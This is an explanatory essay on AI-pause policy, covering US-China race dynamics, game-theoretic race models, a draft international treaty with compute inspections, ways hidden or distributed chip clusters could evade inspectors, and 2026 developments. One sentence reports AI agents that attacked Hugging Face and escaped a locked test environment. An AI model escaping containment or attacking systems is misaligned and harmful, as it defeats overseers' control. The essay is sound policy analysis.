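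Alexander also thinks most Chinese leaders don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly into superintelligence. If he is right, they probably aren't racing towards it, but they also have little reason to stop just because Americans fear it.

China would therefore probably continue during a unilateral American pause, since it would gain ground and nobody would have offered it anything for stopping. Its September statements are much weaker evidence about whether it would join a mutual halt, because it was responding to a plan that openly aimed to keep it behind. Most governments would reject such a plan even if they shared its author's fears about AI.

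### A four-month pause and a twelve-month pause

Suppose the American lead is six months, Chinese developers make one month of progress every month, and the United States pauses alone for either four or 12 months. The table shows how many months of progress each country's best model is ahead of (+) or behind (−) where the American frontier stood when the pause began. In the last column, China slows to half speed once it catches up and has nobody to copy, which happens only in the 12-month pause.

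| Months since the start | US, 4-month pause | US, 12-month pause | China at full speed | China, slower once ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 6 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | +8 | 0 | +6 | +3 |
| 18 | +14 | +6 | +12 | +6 |

After the four-month pause, the United States is still two months ahead and keeps that lead. After the 12-month pause, China is six months ahead if it has kept up its speed. If it has slowed to half speed, it is three months ahead, and the United States catches up six months after resuming.

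More generally, if the lead is $L$ months, the pause lasts $P$ months and $P$ is longer than $L$, then China finishes the pause ahead by

$$r\,(P - L)$$

where $r$ is its speed once it is in front, as a fraction of its speed while following. Nobody has measured $r$, because no Chinese laboratory has yet led the field. It is probably below 1 at first. A laboratory in front has to find out for itself which methods work, and Chinese laboratories would have to do this with much less compute than American ones had.

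But AI could push $r$ up again. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. A Chinese laboratory that caught up with the paused frontier would have models good enough to do similar work, and could use them to speed up its own research while the Americans waited.

Uncertainty about $L$ also makes it risky to plan a pause that uses up most of the lead. If the US government believed the lead was nine months and paused for eight, it would expect to finish one month ahead. If the lead was really four months, it would finish up to four months behind, and might not find out until a Chinese company released the better model.

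American developers would then be the followers, and they could copy too. Copying Chinese models would be easier than copying Claude, because Chinese companies have published the parameters of many of their best models. They might stop publishing them once they were ahead, though. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

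## What models of an AI race say about restraint

China would probably continue if the United States paused alone, but it might act differently if it expected both countries to stop. Each country's best choice depends on what it thinks the other will do. Researchers have used game theory, the study of such choices, to build simplified mathematical models of an AI race. These models show what someone must assume about AI's rewards and dangers to conclude that a rival will never stop, but they can't predict what leaders in Beijing or Washington will decide.

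### One game with three outcomes

A player's best reply is the choice that benefits it most, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone, though both may dislike the result.

Suppose two states can each race to build more capable AI or pause. If only one races, it gains a lead and scores 10, while the other scores −10. If both race or both pause, neither gains a lead and both score 0. But racing may also cause a disaster, such as loss of control over AI, that lowers each state's score by $C$. The chance of disaster is 8 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do.

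If the other state pauses, a state gets 0 by pausing and $10 - 0.08C$ by racing, so racing is better only if $C$ is below 125. If the other state races, a state gets $-10 - 0.08C$ by pausing and $-0.10C$ by racing too. Racing is then better if

$$0.10C - 0.08C < 10$$

which means that $C$ is below 500. The table shows what a state can expect at three different costs of disaster:

| Own choice and the other state's | $C = 100$ | $C = 200$ | $C = 600$ |
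|---|---|---|---|
| Pause while the other pauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the other pauses | 2 | −6 | −38 |
| Pause while the other races | −18 | −26 | −58 |
| Race while the other races | −10 | −20 | −60 |

When a disaster means a loss of 100, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and expect −10, though both would get 0 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

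When a disaster means a loss of 200, each state prefers to do what the other does. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. Both states prefer the first, so a state races only because it fears that the other will.

When each state would lose 600 in a disaster, each pauses whatever the other does. Joining a race that has already started adds only two percentage points to the risk of disaster, but 2 per cent of 600 is an expected loss of 12, more than the 10 that the state loses by falling behind. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish racer.

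The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. He may be assuming that China would continue whatever America did. China could instead be racing only as long as it expects America to race. Its behaviour would look the same in either case while both countries are racing, so its present behaviour can't show which is true.

### Which game is it?

Some company heads describe their situation as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements don't bind the speakers, and they concern companies more than governments.

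Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race between the United States and China has the same structure. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual justification for racing, then racing also makes great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They conclude that states that want above all to survive should prefer to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the more pessimistic case of a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, then finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

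Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be compared with winning. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is enough to make the race an assurance game. If it would be 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough. The post was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be roughly right if disaster were no worse than winning is good, which few people who worry about extinction believe.

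The amount a state loses by falling behind, which is 10 points in the worked example, doesn't affect whether pausing is its best reply to a pause. But it does affect how much the state needs to trust the other to pause. When a disaster means a loss of 200 points, pausing is 6 points better than racing if the other state pauses and 6 points worse if it races. A state should therefore pause if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If falling behind meant losing 30 points instead of 10, pausing would be 26 points worse when the other state raced, and a state would need to be more than 81 per cent sure that the other would pause.

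Someone who dreads a Chinese lead can therefore still consider a mutual pause possible, but they should demand much better evidence that China has stopped. The worse they think a disaster would be, the less confident they need to be that China has stopped. With the original loss of 10, the required confidence is 78 per cent if the harm from a disaster is set at 150, and 8 per cent if it is set at 400.

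### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model of two states deciding whether to impose a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model has four variables: how far one state is ahead, how much better winning is than losing, how much harm uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and how uncertain the technology is.

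In this model, racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing carries no such risk. The pause is temporary, so one of the states still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. This makes pausing more attractive than a permanent ban, which would deny both states the benefits of superintelligence.

A state will pause in response to the other's pause if

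$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a catastrophe on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (winner takes all), $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and $P$ is the other state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state pauses even if the other races. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

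| Conditions | Each pauses if the other does | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$) | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage ($W = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.1$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.2$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 2.2 |

On the first row, two evenly matched states can sustain a pause if they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. That threshold is low for anyone who thinks catastrophe means human extinction. When the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". Uncertainty helps sustain a pause because a state can be less sure that cutting corners would let it win.

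When one state has a large lead, it may pause alone. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other conditions as on the first row. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does once $C$ is above 1.4, but the follower won't pause until $C$ is above 3.6. Between those values the follower races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. This is close to what opponents of a pause expect from China. The leader in the model pauses even though it expects the follower to race, because it would rather accept a greater chance of losing than add to the chance of catastrophe.

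The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a risk of only 5 per cent, and gave a correspondingly smaller boost in speed, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues accept that room for a moratorium seems limited at present, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls of Americans, and the international summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern has spread in the West, but gives little indication of how China's leaders weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

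### Firms that can change speed

Real developers can slow down, watch what a competitor does and speed up again, rather than choosing once between racing and stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that adjust in this way, and ask when the pursuit of profit would lead them to restrain themselves without government intervention.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from zero to full. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction $g$ of full speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms face the same risk, which depends only on the more advanced firm.

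Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits at full speed, and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk of disaster, $\lambda$, stays constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
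- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium and endless racing is not.

The formulas compare the risk with the profit that firms give up by slowing to the speed of safety research. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but is hurt less by its rival's, so it gives up fairly little profit overall. A firm that slows down while its rival races bears the full loss. The middle case is therefore another assurance game, in which slowing down is worthwhile for each firm if the other does the same.

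Fudenberg and Koh use $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in their illustrations. With those values and a risk of 0.3, the firms race if safety research moves at half of full speed, because the risk is below both thresholds, 0.5 and 1. At 80 per cent of full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the risk lies between them and restraint becomes possible. At 90 per cent, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the risk exceeds both and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms don't have to slow down as much.

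Restraint starts when the leader slows down or stops. The follower races until it catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. Whether the leader benefits from restraint depends on what it expects to happen next. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival never does ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to make it race. If safety research is too far behind, the leader won't wait for it at all.

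Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the part about letting the follower catch up would be much harder for countries to accept than for companies. An American company can lose its lead to another without changing the balance of military power, whereas opponents of a pause want to avoid giving up a lead over China.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm releases its models some months after developing them, and its rival sees only the released models. The firm can race in secret during the delay. If firms doing safety research advance at half speed, a firm that races and hides its progress for six months gains a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range of risk, restraint may then last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting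 outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again. Both firms may keep racing until disaster is certain if each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but with moderate trust it can backfire at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when the other stops has a reason to let it stop first.

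### More rivals and more information

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's ability, and each team chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its ability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster.

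The danger depends on the number of teams, on what they know, and on their "enmity", meaning how much they mind a rival's success. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At half enmity, it is half as bad. If nobody knows even their own ability, and ability matters as much as cutting corners, the chance of disaster at full enmity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of teams. Their formulas give these results for two and five teams:

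| What each team knows | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 2 teams, half enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two at either level of enmity, whatever the teams know, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by being reckless. But if ability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can reduce the danger, since a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Less enmity reduces the danger in every row.

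Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that knows it is in a close race has more reason to cut corners. But more information doesn't always increase the danger, since at half enmity it is safer for teams to know everyone's ability than to know only their own.

This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's argument for openness about unreleased models. The main difference is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and can't react to one another, so learning that a rival is close only pushes them to take fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back in response to a rival's restraint, so they benefit from knowing what the rival is doing. Two countries planning a pause might therefore want inspectors who can confirm that no forbidden training is happening without revealing how good each country's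 models are.

A market with many developers may be especially dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms. In the model, having more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the resulting AI to do them more harm than good. Mergers can help in some circumstances in the model. But having fewer developers would also make it easier for one small group to gain exclusive control of the best AI and use it to seize power.

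### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume two players who share the same view of the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists both assumptions among its model's limits. The model also assumes that a second racer adds no risk. Under that assumption, a state whose rival is already racing could join in without making a disaster more likely, which rules out the third case in the worked example.

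Disagreement about the risk can prevent a mutual pause. In the worked example, one state puts the harm from a disaster at 100 and the other puts it at 200. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would pause if its rival did, but it knows its rival won't, so it races too. If the second state instead puts the harm at 600, it pauses even though its rival races. An American government that wanted a mutual pause would therefore have to care at least as much about what Chinese leaders believe as about what Americans believe. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but one mention doesn't show how large he thinks the risk is.

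Leaders also decide whether to race, and their interests can differ from their country's. Suppose each country would lose 200 in a disaster, but one president expects a lead in AI to win the next election and so values it at 20 instead of 10. Racing alone is now worth 4 to that president, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. An authoritarian ruler has no such election to win, but may want a lead to satisfy generals or strengthen his hold on power. But AI that nobody can control would threaten his rule too, and he may fear that more than would an elected leader who expects to leave office in a few years.

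Cheating is a concern even in an assurance game. A state in that game gains nothing by breaking a mutual pause, but it can't see how its rival judges the risks, so it can't be sure the rival has nothing to gain either. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states are tempted to cheat. When a disaster counts as a loss of 100, a state gains 2 by racing alone, so an agreement would need a penalty of more than 2 to remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only one cheat in four, the penalty would have to be more than 8.

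Repeated dealings can create such a penalty, because a state that cheats today can expect its rival to start racing tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues find that this supports cooperation best when artificial general intelligence is unlikely to arrive soon and caution brings good returns in the meantime. The threat weakens as the race nears its end. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash's argument that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building superintelligence and using it are the same act. If a state cheats and its AI gives it a decisive advantage, nobody will be able to punish it afterwards, so inspectors would have to catch it before it finished building the AI.

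## An international halt and the power needed to enforce it

Most people who want a pause want rival countries to join it, with inspectors who could catch violations in time. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable until developers can build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades, and they accept that neither government is ready to sign.

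### What the draft treaty bans

An executive council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. A technical body under the council would do the daily work.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

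| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Fewer than $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the draft treaty would ban a new model of that size. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations. The treaty could not recall those with published parameters, but it would ban anyone from training them further with more than $10^{23}$ operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

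Under the rules on chips, anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to put it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

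Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a job to see whether the owner had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model involves far more traffic between chips than running a finished one. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

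Limits on computing power would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing banned research would also be illegal. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations.

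A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask the council for a surprise inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come next. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

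The council's voting rule weakens this system. Both members must approve a surprise inspection, so China and the United States could each block surprise inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious. But the responses left after a refusal are much more dangerous than an inspection.

### Plan A, and Plan B if China refuses

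The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, wants a deal that slows AI development without stopping it. Its *AI 2040* presents this recommendation, called Plan A, as a story in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A starts much like the draft treaty, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Companies then keep training better models, under a limit that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop, when the models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

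The plan lets AI development continue, partly because its supporters don't expect any deal to last. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Allowing steady progress may also make cheating less tempting, since a secret laboratory would have to overtake legal models that keep improving. Under a complete halt, it would only have to beat models that hadn't improved for years.

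Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. For the same reason, the deal would be harder to sell in Washington. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get either Plan A or the draft treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

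The opening pause would be unilateral unless China joined it at once. The United States leads by about six months, which would give its negotiators very little time, since major arms treaties usually take years. If the talks failed, Plan B would begin with a smaller lead than the United States has now. Lifland treats Plan B as a fallback because he accepts that the lead is far too short to make the risk very small, which he thinks would take many years of slower development.

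### What inspectors would miss

Computing power is one of the most promising things to monitor, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), because frontier AI requires it. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they fill huge buildings and use enormous amounts of electricity, but smaller ones are easier to conceal.

Under the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second. A secret cluster of $N$ chips therefore needs this many seconds for a training run of $C$ operations:

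$$\frac{C}{N \times 10^{15}}$$

The table combines this with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes.

| H100s in the cluster | Could governments find it? | Time to reach the $10^{24}$ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | Owner needn't declare it | 2 years |

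A cluster that might escape detection could thus break the training limit in under two weeks. By itself this wouldn't be a disaster, because the resulting model would have used only a third of the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. Training a model with a hundred times the limit would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. The limit is low partly to leave this margin.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 15,000 of every million H100s unaccounted for. According to Alexander, it calculates that a government using all its hidden chips would need more than ten years to build AI that could improve itself fast enough to give that government a decisive advantage. Supporters of the plan made this estimate, and it would be too long if the government's secret project found or stole much better algorithms.

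A cheat could also spread chips over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach $10^{24}$ operations in about a week if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would be slower, perhaps much slower, because connections between distant sites are worse than those inside a data centre. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips working together as a single cluster wherever they are. But no site would look large enough to declare, so inspectors would have to notice a pattern in chip sales or hear about it from someone involved.

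Research on algorithms would be harder still to detect, because a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews and informants would help. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Inspectors might also spot an unfamiliar technique in an approved training run, though a developer carefully hiding banned research would not use it there.

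Informants are likely to be more useful in democracies. An American engineer who discovered a secret laboratory could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer who reported one would risk prison, and the engineer's relatives might too. The draft requires every government to protect people who report violations and offers them asylum abroad, but a government that is cheating has every reason not to protect them. Chip records and satellite pictures matter so much because they don't depend on a country's openness.

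The draft is also out of date in one important respect. It lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By late 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of this work, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking permitted models to do, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

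Limits on large training runs might not cover the small models that armed drones need, and countries would struggle to agree on direct rules for such weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons.

### Would enforcement need a police state?

Some opponents fear that a halt would create the kind of power it was supposed to prevent. In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite worldwide pause would probably require something close to a world government with strong surveillance powers. As computers improved, more people would be able to break the ban, so enforcement would have to become stricter. He thought this made an indefinite pause much worse than a short one.

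The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few people out of billions would do it, and the police would have to stop every one of them in advance. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He recognised that a despot could use the same system to make his rule almost impossible to overthrow.

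Bostrom distinguished this kind of preventive policing from global governance, in which states solve problems that states cause. A few governments could prevent a nuclear war by agreeing not to start one, without surveilling anyone. So the power needed to enforce an AI halt depends on how many people could break it.

Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. They compare their proposed monitoring system to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and thousands of seals. The agency can track uranium without watching the public. At present, hardly any private individual owns 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so monitoring at that level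 would mostly affect companies.

This is a good answer to the fear of worldwide surveillance, but the draft treaty would still give governments some worrying powers. They could stop AI researchers from publishing and teaching part of their subject, and officials would track the researchers' careers. In a democracy, courts could strike down abuses of these powers. The Chinese government already has such powers over its scientists and few limits on how it uses them, so the treaty would probably change less there.

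The council would also give an authoritarian government influence over other countries. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from a Chinese inspector as well as an American one. China could withhold its approval because the model was dangerous, or because the company competed with a Chinese one. Giving other countries seats on the council wouldn't remove China's veto.

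Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the system, but think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If it is decades away, people would give up some freedom now to prevent a danger they might have managed in other ways.

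### When fewer chips are enough

Nuclear material differs from computing power because the amount of uranium in a bomb doesn't shrink by two-thirds every year. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about that fast. If it continued, the number of H100s that could do the work of today's 16 after $t$ years would be

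$$\frac{16}{3^t}$$

| Years of progress | H100s that could do the work of today's 16 | Time for 16 H100s to match today's $10^{24}$ run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 0.07 | 3 days |

After about two and a half years, one chip could do what takes 16 today. After five years, a good gaming computer might be enough. Scher and colleagues don't expect a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and today's algorithms to be dangerous, so reaching this point wouldn't itself be a disaster. Nobody knows where danger starts, but if it starts at a thousand times as much computation, then at the same rate of progress a gaming computer would take about six years longer to reach that level.

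Eventually, monitoring data centres would not be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers, and say it would be wrong to try. Their proposed research ban is meant to avoid the need for this. If the ban slowed progress to, say, 30 per cent a year, it would take more than ten years instead of two and a half for one chip to do the work of 16. A single discovery could still undo much of that delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

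The treaty would therefore restrict thousands of researchers so that governments never have a reason to watch billions of computer users. For a halt of a few years, this looks workable, and the comparison with nuclear inspections mostly holds. Barnett's objection is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, because each leak, discovery or cheaper chip would give governments a reason to extend surveillance, and they seldom give up such powers.

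The supporters of Plan A largely accept this. Alexander writes that stopping technical progress completely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", which is one reason they want to finish within a few decades at most. Plan A ends around 2040 with the American and Chinese governments giving AI systems the final say over their nuclear weapons, so that nobody can seize power and launch them. The American president and the leader of China still run their countries day to day. But AI that blocked every coup would protect a dictator as well as a democracy. Unless the agreement left room for people to remove their rulers, it could contribute to lock-in.

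### From Paris to Bridgetown

No government has proposed anything like these treaties. The nearest recent text is the Paris Call, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it on 9 November 2026. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

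The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and build ways to shut down their models, even during training. The signatories also want to share warnings about serious incidents. The text doesn't limit how capable a model may become or require anyone to stop training. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

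UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for more than voluntary pauses. In September he warned that they would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump gathered technology executives that month to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

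On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop the framework.

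Scher and colleagues expect any treaty to grow in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building measures. The Paris Call, a UN framework and the hotline between Washington and Beijing could be early steps.

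## Slowing development while democracies keep their lead

A treaty with China would take years to negotiate, even if both governments wanted one. During 2026 many people inside the AI companies came to support a middle position, in which American companies would slow down now, but only as much as their lead over China allows. They hope to gain time for safety research without leaving an authoritarian government with the best models.

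### From the July letter to a three-step plan

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers, and Amodei among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They wanted the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

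Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several alarming disclosures that preceded the letter. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June it said Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a locked test environment.

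OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down briefly that summer, each on its own terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California similarly called on the companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework immediately (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

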